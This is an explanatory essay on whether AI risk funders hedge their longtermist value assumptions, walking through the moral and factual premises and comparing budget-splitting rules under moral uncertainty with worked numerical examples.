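# How AI risk funders have hedged their value assumptions, and whether it changed where the money went

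## Which value assumptions AI risk funding rests on, and what hedging them means

AI risk funding is philanthropic money meant to lower the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe. It pays for staff and computing power, mainly at non-profit research groups. Some of these groups do technical safety research, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend and to detect when they do not. Others work on AI governance (laws, company policies and agreements between countries) or on security. Funders also pay for training and career programmes that bring new people into this work, which they call field-building. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes grants that include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under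 control, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on the progress of AI.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest AI risk funder. Its money comes mainly from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), Coefficient gave about $409 million in 2025. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, gave $60 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave $35 million. Until 2026, SFF distributed the money of a single donor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Newer funders such as the OpenAI Foundation are growing quickly, but funding is still concentrated enough that one organisation's assumptions about value could steer most of it.

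A donor can support work on AI risk simply because a catastrophe would kill people who are alive today. Much of the early case also appealed to the interests of future people. In *The Moral Value of the Far Future* (2014), Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky described an idea popular in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The idea is that most of the people a donor can help have not been born yet. His *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) announced that AI risk would be a major priority that year, citing the cause's importance, neglectedness and tractability. Its importance depends a good deal on how much the far future counts. Later, in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO*, Karnofsky described his side of the organisation's work as causes aimed directly at the very long-run future.

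### The argument, premise by premise

Longtermism is the view that effects on the long-term future are a key moral priority. The strong form says these effects usually matter most, and its standard defence is Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). Applied to AI risk, their argument has roughly the following parts.

1. Future people count as much as people alive now. (Moral.)
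2. There may be a vast number of them. (Factual.)
3. Value adds up across people, so a future with many more good lives in it is much better. (Moral.)
4. Money spent now can slightly lower the probability of extinction or of something comparably bad. (Factual.) A slight reduction multiplied by a vast number of lives is a huge expected benefit.
5. A funder should choose the option with the highest expected value. (Methodological.)

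A factual premise is one that evidence can in principle settle, even if nobody has the evidence yet. A moral premise is about what matters, which evidence cannot settle. A methodological premise is a rule for making decisions from facts and values. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* sorts the organisation's uncertainty the same way, as "empirical, moral, and methodological".

Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. To estimate it for AI safety spending, Greaves and MacAskill start with a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe over the coming century, which they consider highly conservative because expert estimates tend to fall between 1% and 10%. They then guess that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of these catastrophes. Multiplying the two gives a reduction in risk of 0.001 percentage points, or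 one chance in 100,000. If there will be 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) future people, that is worth a billion lives, or 100 lives per $100 spent. Their benchmark for the best near-term spending is anti-malarial bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100, so by these figures AI safety spending is 4,000 times better.

The lowest of their three population estimates, 10¹⁴, assumes that humanity lasts about a million years, as a mammalian species might, with ten billion lives in each century and nobody ever leaving Earth. Their main estimate, 10²⁴, allows for some chance of space settlement or conscious digital minds, and on that figure $100 does as much good as saving a trillion lives. Large futures dominate these averages. A 50% chance that no one comes after us only halves the expected number, but a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years multiplies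 the lowest estimate by a hundred.

One value assumption behind AI risk funding is that future people count equally. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, by Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, states this as the principle that the moral importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens. 80,000 Hours' *Longtermism*, a popular statement of the view, uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where a child may step on it many years later. Few people think the delay excuses the carelessness. But some economists apply a rate of pure time preference, which gives well-being less weight simply because it comes later, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that even a modest rate defeats their argument. At 1% a year, the entire future weighs about as much as a single undiscounted century. On their other figures, AI safety would then save about 0.01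 lives per $100, fewer than bednets do. They reply that moral philosophers almost universally reject such discounting. Economists are more divided. Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey in which 38% of specialists in discounting endorsed a zero rate.

Person-affecting views reject the claim that value adds up. They hold that an outcome can only be worse if it is worse for somebody. Extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but it isn't worse for the generations who never come to exist, so the 10¹⁴ is not counted. Greaves and MacAskill concede that the case for preventing extinction may need a controversial view about population, but they give another argument for AI safety work. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals, or a dictator who controlled one, might rule a populous civilisation for as long as civilisation lasts. There would be a great many people either way, some of them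 perhaps digital, and safety work would change how well their lives went. Only "narrow" person-affecting views, which refuse to compare outcomes that contain different people, reject this argument too, and Greaves and MacAskill find those views implausible for this reason. So a funder who takes person-affecting views seriously might keep the AI safety budget the same size but move money within it, from preventing extinction to preventing a bad permanent regime.

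Non-aggregationists hold that small benefits to each of an enormous number of people do not add up to an obligation. Greaves and MacAskill answer that this view would also excuse people from voting or cutting their carbon emissions, since the expected benefit to any one other person is tiny in both cases.

The factual premises are more fragile than the large numbers make them seem. A long future requires low risk in every later century as well as in this one. In a model by the philosopher David Thorstad, described on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, if the risk is 20% per century, eliminating this century's risk is worth at most five times the value of a single century, which is large but far from astronomical. People who think the danger is grave and lasting therefore have less reason to accept the astronomical version of the argument.

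The price of risk reduction is softer still. Greaves and MacAskill say outright that there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. They also work out what it would take to lose. Keep the future at 10¹⁴ people, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.001%, and suppose that $1 billion removes only 0.001% of that. The yield falls to 0.001 lives per $100, which is 25 times worse than bednets. They call this combination unreasonable, and allow that the matter is contentious. What strikes me as more important than who is right about the numbers is — 

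that the verdict flips without any change of values: the same moral premises support AI safety on one set of guesses and bednets on the other.

The argument also applies to the next dollar spent, not to every dollar. Greaves and MacAskill wrote when Open Philanthropy was spending under $30 million a year on AI risk, and they call that neglect crucial to their case. Coefficient now expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, as much as the total spending in their example. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney stress the gap between the minimal longtermism that the standard arguments establish and a more expansive kind that would justify much larger investments.

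The last assumption is that funders should maximise expected value. Suppose a funder can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but it will almost certainly save nobody. Someone who discounts tiny probabilities would save the thousand. Greaves and MacAskill regard such discounting as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail, though they tentatively conclude that the argument survives. The strength of the objection depends on the size of the donation. They put the chance of success at one in 100,000 for $1 billion, which is higher than the one-in-a-million risks that lead people to wear cycle helmets. For a donor with $10,000, the chance might be one in ten billion.

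Some people who work at the funders do not consider the danger remote. Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog), who works on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, wrote in *lukeprog's Quick takes* that, on his own reasoning, superintelligence built under anything close to current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone. He is more agnostic once he takes other people's views into account. His view weakens the complaint about tiny probabilities but does not remove it, because any particular grant may still have a very small chance of averting a large danger.

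Greaves and MacAskill think risk aversion strengthens their case, since a cautious person wants to avoid catastrophes. That holds for a funder who fears a ruined world, but one who fears spending her money and achieving nothing has a reason to buy bednets instead.

### Hedging over values and hedging over facts

A hedge is a rule or institution that should keep a budget reasonable if one of its central assumptions is wrong. A hedge covers values rather than facts if a funder who knew all the facts could still need it. Such a funder would know when transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did) will arrive, how likely it is to go wrong, and what each grant would do about it. She might still not know how much a life ten thousand years from now should weigh against a life today.

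Hedging across AI timelines, which are estimates of when transformative AI will arrive, is different from hedging value assumptions. One Coefficient Giving team plans for arrival within the next few years, while the organization's other AI teams "hedge across different possible timelines". This sensibly protects against a wrong forecast, but it doesn't help anyone who doubts that the far future should dominate, because the money stays within AI on every timeline. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that longtermists who cannot yet find a good grant could fund research, or invest the money and spend it later. Both options also protect against ignorance of the facts while still assuming longtermist values.

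Many mechanisms address only uncertainty about facts, even when their sponsors present them as tests of fundamental assumptions. A prize for the best argument about when AI will arrive can change the probability a funder assigns to a given date. A panel whose members disagree about which research will work, but agree that the long-term future comes first, hedges against factual mistakes but not against that shared value.

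Open Philanthropy's notion of a worldview combines moral, factual and methodological beliefs, which makes them harder to sort. A funder that divides its budget between worldviews hedges over all three at once. Or it may not be hedging. Coefficient Giving points out that dividing the money can be right on expected-value grounds alone, because the best opportunities in any one area run out. A divided budget is therefore weak evidence that the funder was responding to moral doubt.

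### What a hedge could change

Hedging across values could change AI safety's share of total giving, the mix of work within AI safety, or the reasons funders state.

Funding for AI can rise in dollars without rising as a share of a funder's giving. Coefficient Giving more than doubled its AI safety commitments between 2024 and 2025, but it is also expanding its global health and animal welfare giving, and it attributes the urgency of the AI work to shorter timelines and an expected wave of new donors. The share also depends on what counts as AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorted 89 recommended organisations by cause, based on their websites, and put AI's share at 86% of about $34 million.

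A funder can change which AI risk work it supports without changing the share of its giving that goes to AI risk. If the very long-term future outweighs everything else, and humanity would recover from any disaster short of extinction, then preventing extinction matters overwhelmingly more than preventing lesser catastrophes. Coefficient Giving, then called the Open Philanthropy Project, set out that reasoning and contrasted it with its own programme, which also covered disasters that might kill a large fraction of the world's population without directly threatening extinction. Even committed longtermists disagree about which work to fund, and Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that many interventions rival existential risk reduction in expected value. Donors also have other reasons for favouring some work. Muehlhauser reports that Good Ventures does not consider itself the right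 funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, a limit that affects which AI safety work gets money but has no obvious connection with longtermism.

Stated reasons are the easiest of the three to change. In *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, Barnes listed organisations that had replaced "longtermism" with "global catastrophic risks", including Open Philanthropy, which renamed its longtermist community-growth team. Barnes, who was mildly against the shift, guessed that worries about public relations drove almost all of it. More recently EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds, closed its Long-Term Future Fund, which by EA Funds' count had made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million since 2017. EA Funds says the replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, focuses primarily on technical AI safety and AI governance. According to Manifund, the outgoing managers attributed the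 closure partly to institutional friction over certain kinds of grant, which is a separate reason from doubt about longtermism.

Open Philanthropy also renamed its AI programme, from "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI", but said that the vast majority of its funding still went to reducing catastrophic risk. To explain its continued focus on worst-case catastrophes, it cited markets that neglect safety, competition that discourages it and governments that respond slowly. These reasons explain why the work is neglected without referring to the far future, but they don't explain why a catastrophe would matter so much. Funders can also back the same work for different reasons. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, SFF and Schmidt Sciences, a general science foundation, among the supporters of one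 safety research group.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether any hedge made a difference. Theory and calculation show what hedging would imply for funding, and simulations show how it would divide a hypothetical budget, but none of them shows that a funder acted on the results. Scholarship shows how well the value assumptions stand up to objections. Funders' documents record intentions and explanations. Contests and case records are closer to actual decisions because they may show what a winning essay or a panel's vote led to. Grant data show where the money went but seldom why, so attributing a shift to a hedge also requires a document or case record.

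## Theory: rules for dividing a budget under moral uncertainty

Suppose a funder has $100 million to give away and is unsure which of three views about what matters is right. Her credence, or degree of confidence, is 45% in a longtermist view, 35% in a near-term human view and 20% in an animal-inclusive view. The best use of the money is AI safety work on the longtermist view, global health on the near-term human view, and campaigns for farm animals on the animal-inclusive view. To keep the sums simple, assume at first that, on each view, the other two causes have no value, and that the last dollar spent on a cause does as much good as the first.

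Philosophers have proposed several rules for someone in her position. They designed these rules for moral theories rather than whole worldviews, so the example is tidier than any actual budget. Even in the example, with the credences fixed, AI work can get anything from nothing to the full $100 million, depending on the rule and one or two accompanying assumptions.

### My favourite theory

The simplest rule is for the funder to act on the theory in which she has the highest credence. That theory is longtermism, so she gives $100 million to AI work, as she would if she had no doubts.

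The rule is easy to apply and never requires weighing one theory's values against another's. It also fits the way many people behave. Gustafsson (2022) points out in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that they call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and act accordingly.

One problem is that the answer depends on how she counts theories. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten versions, and 10% in egoism. Each version of utilitarianism gets only 9%, so her favourite theory is egoism. The same thing can happen with the $100 million. If the funder's 45% credence in longtermism is split between a version focused on extinction (25%) and one focused on lasting bad regimes (20%), the near-term human view, at 35%, becomes the favourite, and global health gets everything. Gustafsson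 had earlier proposed fixing this by counting two versions as one theory only if she is certain they will never conflict about what to do. That doesn't help here, because the two versions of longtermism would recommend different grants.

The rule also ignores stakes. It follows a theory that is only slightly more probable than its rival, even if the choice matters little on that theory and a great deal on the rival. Defenders used to reply that stakes can't be compared across theories, but Gustafsson, a former defender, has since given an argument against the rule that needs no such comparison. Suppose an agent gives two theories 50% each. She knows that a new argument will soon move one of them to 60% and the other to 40%, but not which. She will then choose between a safe option, worth 4 on both theories, and a gamble, worth 5 on whichever theory is then ahead and 1 on the other. If she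 follows the rule, she always takes the gamble. But if the first theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the new argument favours it, so the gamble is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on average, less than the safe option's 4. The same calculation applies if the second theory is true. The rule therefore gives her a worse expected result than the safe option on both theories.

The options in this case depend on the news, which is a little odd, but Gustafsson gives a more complicated case in which they don't. A funder who moved her whole budget whenever a new argument made a different view seem most likely would risk the same loss.

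### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend the most popular rule. The choiceworthiness of an option, on a given theory, is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, all things considered. The funder multiplies each theory's figure by her credence in that theory, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total:

expected choiceworthiness of option a = p₁ × CW₁(a) + p₂ × CW₂(a) + p₃ × CW₃(a)

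The main argument for maximising expected choiceworthiness is that maximising expected value is the standard way to handle uncertainty about facts, and people should treat moral uncertainty the same way unless there is a special reason not to. The rule also gets some ordinary cases right. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe someone who is 60% confident that eating meat is fine, gives 40% credence to its being as bad as cannibalism, and only slightly prefers the taste. She should probably order the vegetarian dish, but the "my favourite theory" rule, which follows only the moral theory she finds most likely, would have her eat the meat.

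Suppose that a dollar to each view's own cause does the same amount of good on some common scale. Each dollar is then worth 0.45 if it goes to AI work, 0.35 if it goes to global health and 0.20 if it goes to animals. Every dollar is worth most in AI work, so AI work gets the full $100 million. If a dollar for animals does more than 2.25 times as much good as a dollar for the other causes, the animal campaigns get all the money instead. The funder's doubts affect which cause is chosen, but the rule never divides the money unless returns diminish as a cause receives more funding.

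### The exchange rate between theories

The common scale is the weak point, because moral theories include no rule for converting their units into those of other theories. Philosophers call this the problem of intertheoretic comparison, and Gustafsson likens it to having two currencies and no exchange rate.

Open Philanthropy gave an example in a 2018 update on how it divided its capital. It compared the view that a chicken has at least 1% of the moral weight of a human with the view that it has none. If a funder has 50% credence in each view and uses the value of a human life as the unit, a chicken is worth at least 0.005 on average. Helping 300,000 chickens is then at least as good as helping 1,500 humans, and so better than helping 1,000.

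If she instead uses the value of a chicken's life as the unit, a human is worth 100 chickens on the animal-inclusive view and some astronomical number, say a billion, on the human-centred view. With the same credences as before, the average is about 500 million, so 300,000 chickens no longer outweigh one person. The answer flips because averaging chickens per human gives a different exchange rate from averaging humans per chicken. In each case, the view that assigns the much larger number dominates the average.

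Open Philanthropy's illustrative prices were $1 to improve 1,000 chicken-years and $500 to improve one human-year. At those prices, the chicken campaigns are 2,500 times better value with the human unit, but the human charity is about 1,000 times better with the chicken unit and the figure of a billion. Open Philanthropy found the human unit more intuitive, because the animal-inclusive view seems to imply that more value is at stake in the world overall, but it knew of no clear principle for choosing between the units.

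Changing the unit also changes the answer for AI risk. Open Philanthropy thought there was a substantial chance, "easily over 10%", that it would eventually come to value preventing extinction at least a trillion times more highly than a count of present lives would suggest. Suppose the longtermist view in the example uses that trillionfold figure, while the two near-term views value preventing extinction at the roughly eight billion people now alive. If the unit is one present life, preventing extinction is worth 45% of eight billion trillion lives, or about 3.6 × 10²¹. If the unit is preventing extinction, a present life is worth one eight-billionth on the near-term views and practically nothing on the longtermist one. The average then makes preventing extinction worth about 14.5 billion lives, which is less than twice the near-term figure and smaller than the first result by a factor of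 about 250 billion.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that different moral theories might all be measurable on one universal scale. Doubters find it hard to see what scale could hold, for example, both an absolutist ethics that recognises only permissions and prohibitions and a utilitarianism that recognises only better and worse outcomes. Open Philanthropy also worried about method. Some people are near-termists because they distrust explicit calculations that rest on speculation, and assigning that distrust a probability and feeding it into an explicit calculation begs the question against them.

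### When one high-stakes view takes the whole budget

Even with an agreed scale, a view with small credence and huge stakes can determine the whole allocation. Open Philanthropy gives the case of two worldviews with credences of 80% and 20%, where the less likely one would offer opportunities 1,000 times as good. Multiplying credence by value gives 0.8 and 200, so the less likely view wins by 250 to one. On the most cautious of Greaves and MacAskill's population estimates, AI safety spending does 4,000 times as much good as bednets. If a life counts the same on both views, any credence in longtermism above about one in 4,000 is enough to send the full $100 million to AI safety. On their main estimate, the threshold is one in 40 trillion. Research that raised the example's 45% credence to 60% or lowered it to 10% would therefore not change the allocation.

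Philosophers call this fanaticism. It can favor causes other than longtermism. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine someone who is almost sure that insects feel nothing, but who reads that about 10¹⁹ of them are alive at any time. Her credence that insects are sentient is tiny but still much larger than one in 10¹¹, so she devotes nearly all her time and money to a project she considers almost certainly worthless.

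Some philosophers accept the conclusion. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think it is unclear whether fanaticism is a mistake, and avoiding it has drawbacks. Newberry and Ord cite Nick Beckstead's result that, under uncertainty about facts, any approach must either be reckless about tiny probabilities, be too timid to take a minute extra risk for an arbitrarily larger gain, or rank options inconsistently from one choice to the next.

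Another remedy is to rescale the theories to a common scale before averaging. The funder might set the worst available option to 0 and the best to 1 on every theory, or equalise the variance of the values that each theory assigns. This keeps a view with 1% credence from dominating just because its stakes are enormous. But it doesn't spread her money across causes. In the $100 million example, each view's own cause now scores 1 and the others score 0, so AI work still gets everything.

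It also introduces a new problem. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate it with a grantmaker who has three good applications and gives weight to both human-only and all-species utilitarianism.

| Application | All-species value | Humans-only value |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

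With equal credences and only the first three applications, rescaling each column to the same range makes disease eradication the best grant. Adding the rat experiment, which nobody would fund, widens the all-species range from 10 to 70. Rescaling then shrinks the differences among the good applications on that theory, and cash transfers become the best grant. Measuring the spread only across serious contenders fixes this case. But Gustafsson argues that his objection to "my favourite theory" also applies to variance rescaling.

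### The moral parliament

Bostrom (2009) sketched a different idea, a metaphor he considered roughly right but somewhat underspecified. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it, and she does what the parliament decides. In the example, the parliament would have 45 longtermist delegates, 35 near-term human ones and 20 animal-inclusive ones.

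Under simple majority rule, a theory with more than 50% of the parliament's delegates would decide every vote. Newberry and Ord instead favour proportional chances voting, in which an option with 20% of the votes has a 20% chance of winning. The delegates negotiate before the vote, and because even a small party might win the draw, the others have a reason to offer it something. To prevent an unlucky draw from leading to a killing, Newberry and Ord have the delegates bargain and vote in the belief that a lottery will follow, but then choose the option with the most votes.

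The parliamentary approach is attractive because it finds compromises. In Newberry and Ord's example, a diner whose credence is split among four views about animals chooses between pork, clams and lentil curry. Only some delegates rank the curry first, but none strongly objects to it, so it probably wins. The approach needs no exchange rate between the views' values, and a view doesn't get more seats for treating every decision as extremely important.

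For the $100 million, the parliament works less well than its reputation suggests, because whether it hedges depends on how averse to risk its designer makes the delegates. A 45/35/20 split gives each delegate what the lottery would give on average, so delegates who care only about averages have no reason to bargain for it. If they all vote for their own cause, AI work gets 45 votes, the most of any option, and takes the whole budget. If they are even slightly averse to risk, they all prefer the split to the lottery, and it wins unanimously.

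Newberry and Ord consider inconsistency the major theoretical defect of the parliamentary approach. Suppose three theories each hold a third of the seats. The first ranks option A over B over C, the second B over C over A, and the third C over A over B. Two thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A funder who took these choices one at a time could switch from C to B, from B to A, and then from A back to C. She could avoid this by putting every decision of her life to a single vote, but no one could carry out such a vote.

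### Nash bargaining

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt drop the voting and keep the bargaining. They use a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargains between people, with each theory in the place of a person and each theory's credence as its weight. Let u be the value of an option on a theory, and d the value on that theory of the disagreement point, which is what happens if the parties reach no agreement. The funder picks the option that maximises

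(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × (u₃ − d₃)^p₃

Taking logarithms turns this into a credence-weighted sum, p₁ ln(u₁ − d₁) + p₂ ln(u₂ − d₂) + p₃ ln(u₃ − d₃). Logarithms rise steeply near zero and flatten out after that, so a gain for a theory that has almost nothing counts for more than the same gain for a theory that already has plenty.

Write a, h and w for the millions of dollars that go to AI work, global health and animal welfare, and set the disagreement point at zero for all three views, as if no agreement meant no grants. Each view values only its own cause, so the funder maximises

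0.45 ln a + 0.35 ln h + 0.20 ln w, where a + h + w = 100.

At the best split, moving a dollar from one cause to another cannot help, so 0.45/a = 0.35/h = 0.20/w. With a budget of 100, this gives a = 45, h = 35 and w = 20. Making every longtermist value a trillion times larger would not change the split, because multiplying a value by a constant only adds a constant to its logarithm. A high-stakes view therefore cannot dominate the budget, and the rule needs no exchange rate between views.

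The neat 45/35/20 depends on the views having nothing in common. A near-term human view might well put a value on AI work, since an AI catastrophe would kill people alive now. Suppose that on this view a dollar of AI work is worth 0.8 of a dollar of global health. The funder now maximises

0.45 ln a + 0.35 ln(0.8a + h) + 0.20 ln w.

Animal welfare still gets $20 million, because the other two terms carry 80% of the weight and depend only on how the rest is spent. That leaves $80 million for AI work and global health, so h = 80 − a, and the value on the near-term human view is 80 − 0.2a. Moving money from global health to AI work raises the longtermist term at a rate of 0.45/a and lowers the near-term human term at a rate of 0.07/(80 − 0.2a). The gain exceeds the loss until a = 225, far above the $80 million available, so AI work should get all $80 million and global health nothing.

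The near-term human view, with 35% credence, can lose its entire budget even if it values AI work less than its own cause, global health. If it valued AI work a quarter as much as global health, the split would be 60/20/20. If it valued AI work about 0.44 times as much or more, global health would get nothing.

Much of this result depends on the disagreement point. On the near-term human view, 45/35/20 is worth 0.8 × 45 + 35 = 71, and 80/0/20 is worth 64. A representative of that view who could fall back on her own $35 million would refuse the deal. She accepts it only because her alternative is zero. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt admit that with theories, unlike people, there is no fact about what would happen if talks broke down. They suggest several candidates for the disagreement point, including the worst available result for each theory and a lottery in which each theory's preferred option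 is chosen with a probability equal to the credence in that theory. Here the worst available result is worth zero on all three views and leads to 80/0/20. The lottery is worth 71 on the near-term human view and leads back to 45/35/20. No moral argument settles which of the two to use, but the choice moves $35 million into or out of AI safety.

A poorly chosen disagreement point can even bring fanaticism back. Suppose we have 99% credence in a theory on which a breakdown in bargaining is a thousand times worse than losing the argument, and 1% credence in a rival on which a breakdown is only slightly bad. The 99% theory's bargaining position is then so weak that the outcome can be whatever the 1% theory ranks highest.

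Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also object that their own formula may not capture what attracts people to splitting their donations. It rates a guaranteed 45/35/20 split no better than drawing lots for the whole $100 million at those odds, because both have the same expected value on each moral view. People drawn to splitting would not usually be just as happy to draw lots.

The other complaint is that the result of Nash bargaining depends on which choices are bundled together. They imagine someone who must either kill one person or let two die, and who must also give $1 million either to reduce extinction risk or to help homeless people. She divides her credence equally between utilitarianism, on which the donation matters far more, and common-sense morality, on which the killing does. If she bargains over the choices separately, she flips a coin for each. If she bargains over them together,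 she lets the two die and funds extinction risk reduction, so each choice follows the theory on which it matters more. A funder has the same problem in deciding whether to bargain over one year's budget or ten. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that their own bargaining approach is inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, though they think fanaticism is the best ground for disagreeing.

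### Proportional shares and property rights

Many donors simply divide their money in proportion to their credences. View i gets pᵢ × $100 million, so the split is again 45/35/20. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, a Happier Lives Institute working paper by the philosopher Harry Lloyd, opens with a donor who has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and considers giving 60% of her donations to that cause. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant 2022) describes a similar approach as internal bargaining, in which each theory's representative receives resources in proportion to the donor's credence in that theory.

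The appeal of splitting is mostly intuitive, because it feels like the fair response to being torn between theories. It also requires no exchange rate between them, and the result doesn't depend on how the funder counts theories, because two versions of longtermism with 25% and 20% credence get the same total as one with 45%.

But simply splitting a budget between moral views can be wasteful. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, imagine a donor with equal credence in two views: that it is good to create more happy people, and that it is wrong to create anyone. She gives half her money to a fertility programme and half to contraception, and the effects cancel out. Malaria nets would have been better on both views. A funder who paid for lobbying on both sides of an AI bill would have the same problem.

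This solution treats the shares as property. Each representative owns a share, which she can spend as she likes or commit through contracts with the others. Without a contract, her share goes to her favourite cause, so the disagreement point is the proportional split. Nash's formula then picks the contract, without the credence weights because the shares already reflect them. In the fertility case, a dollar is worth +10 or −10 to each view depending on which programme it funds, and +3 to both if it buys nets. Splitting the money yields zero for both views, while spending it all on nets yields 3 per dollar for both, so all the money goes to nets.

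In the 0.8 case, this gives AI work $35 million less than Nash bargaining from zero does. The longtermist representative wants the near-term human representative's $35 million, but can offer nothing in return that global health spending doesn't provide more cheaply. No contract makes one of them better off without making another worse off, so the split stays at 45/35/20.

Trade can also take money away from AI safety. This happens if we add pandemic preparedness to the earlier case, in which each view gives no value to the others' favourite causes, and give it a value of 0.7 on both the longtermist and the near-term human views. If the two representatives pool their $80 million and spend it on pandemics, each gets a value of 56, compared with 45 and 35 on their own. Nash's formula selects this contract. The longtermist representative accepts it willingly, even though AI work, the favourite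 cause of the most credible view, gets nothing.

An obvious objection to ownership by credence is that it ignores the stakes. Longtermism gets 45% whether this is an ordinary decade or the most dangerous one in history. Lloyd replies that trade makes up for this, because a theory's representative can concede choices that matter little to the theory in exchange for influence over those that matter most. A longtermist representative could spend heavily now and repay the others later, if they were willing to accept later money in exchange. Such a trade would change when she could spend her endowment without making it larger.

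Some decisions, such as whether to endorse a bill, can't be split between moral theories. For these, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest holding a lottery among the theories and letting their representatives trade before the draw, or simply choosing the option most likely to win. They disagree among themselves about whether randomising is acceptable.

### What the hedge costs

The table shows the split between AI work, global health and animal welfare, in millions of dollars. The middle column shows the split if each view values only its own cause, and the last column shows it if the near-term human view values AI work at 0.8.

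| Rule | Own cause only | AI work valued at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| My favourite theory | 100/0/0 | 100/0/0 |
| Expected choiceworthiness, equal stakes | 100/0/0 | 100/0/0 |
| Expected choiceworthiness, animal stakes four times higher | 0/0/100 | 0/0/100 |
| Parliament, risk-neutral delegates | 100/0/0 | 100/0/0 |
| Nash bargaining from zero | 45/35/20 | 80/0/20 |
| Property rights | 45/35/20 | 45/35/20 |

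Splitting the money lowers expected choiceworthiness. If each view values only its own cause and the stakes are equal, spending everything on AI work scores 45 and the proportional split scores 0.45 × 45 + 0.35 × 35 + 0.20 × 20 = 36.5, a loss of 19%. If longtermist stakes are vastly higher, the loss approaches 55%, the share of the money that goes to other causes. But the split guarantees that at least $20 million goes to the right cause, whichever of the three views is right. If everything goes to AI work, the funder's own credences imply a 55% chance that none of it does. Someone who accepts expected choiceworthiness has no reason to accept a lower score for that guarantee. Someone who doubts that the views share a scale can reply that the 19% and the 55% don't measure anything.

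None of this shows that a funder follows any of these rules, and a budget alone could not show it either. Property rights and Nash bargaining from zero both produce a 45/35/20 budget. So does expected choiceworthiness if stakes are equal and the value of each cause grows with the logarithm of spending on it, because the funder would then be maximising the same sum as in Nash bargaining. An outsider who saw an 80/0/20 budget might conclude that the funder gave no weight to global health, when she had given it 35% credence and bargained away its share.

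Kaczmarek and colleagues say that Open Philanthropy's main donors appear to have followed proportionality in promising billions, but call the stated rationale somewhat imprecise. In its 2018 update, Open Philanthropy called an equal split between two worldviews "a blunt and unprincipled approach" but a useful starting point. It wanted to adjust the split for its credence in each worldview, the total value at stake, and the deals that supporters of the worldviews might have made before anyone knew the facts. It had not settled on a way to combine these, and the funders of Good Ventures had the final say.

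## Calculations: how much of the case for AI risk funding depends on longtermism

The $100 million example arbitrarily assumed that, under the near-term human view, a dollar of AI work is worth 0.8 of a dollar of global health work. If the true figure is above 1, someone who cares only about people alive today should still prefer to fund AI safety, and hedging against longtermism would move little of the money. If it is 0.01, most of the AI budget depends on longtermism.

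### What a government should pay

Carl Shulman, who has advised Open Philanthropy, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley argue in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* (2024) that the case for preventing catastrophes doesn't depend on longtermism. They apply standard cost-benefit analysis, which US agencies already use for road safety and pollution rules, to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people.

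Shulman and Thornley take their risk figures mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimates a 10% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, a 3% chance that engineered pandemics will, and a 5% chance that a full-scale nuclear war will occur. Together these make at least 17% per century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. A catastrophe of this size would kill at least five people in nine, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative. They also cite a survey of machine learning researchers whose median answer was 5%.

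They then list measures against all three dangers, such as monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, and expect the whole package to cost less than $400 billion over a decade. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of that. They assume the package lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They support this number with a thought experiment in which they consider all the worlds that fit our evidence, and they think the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them.

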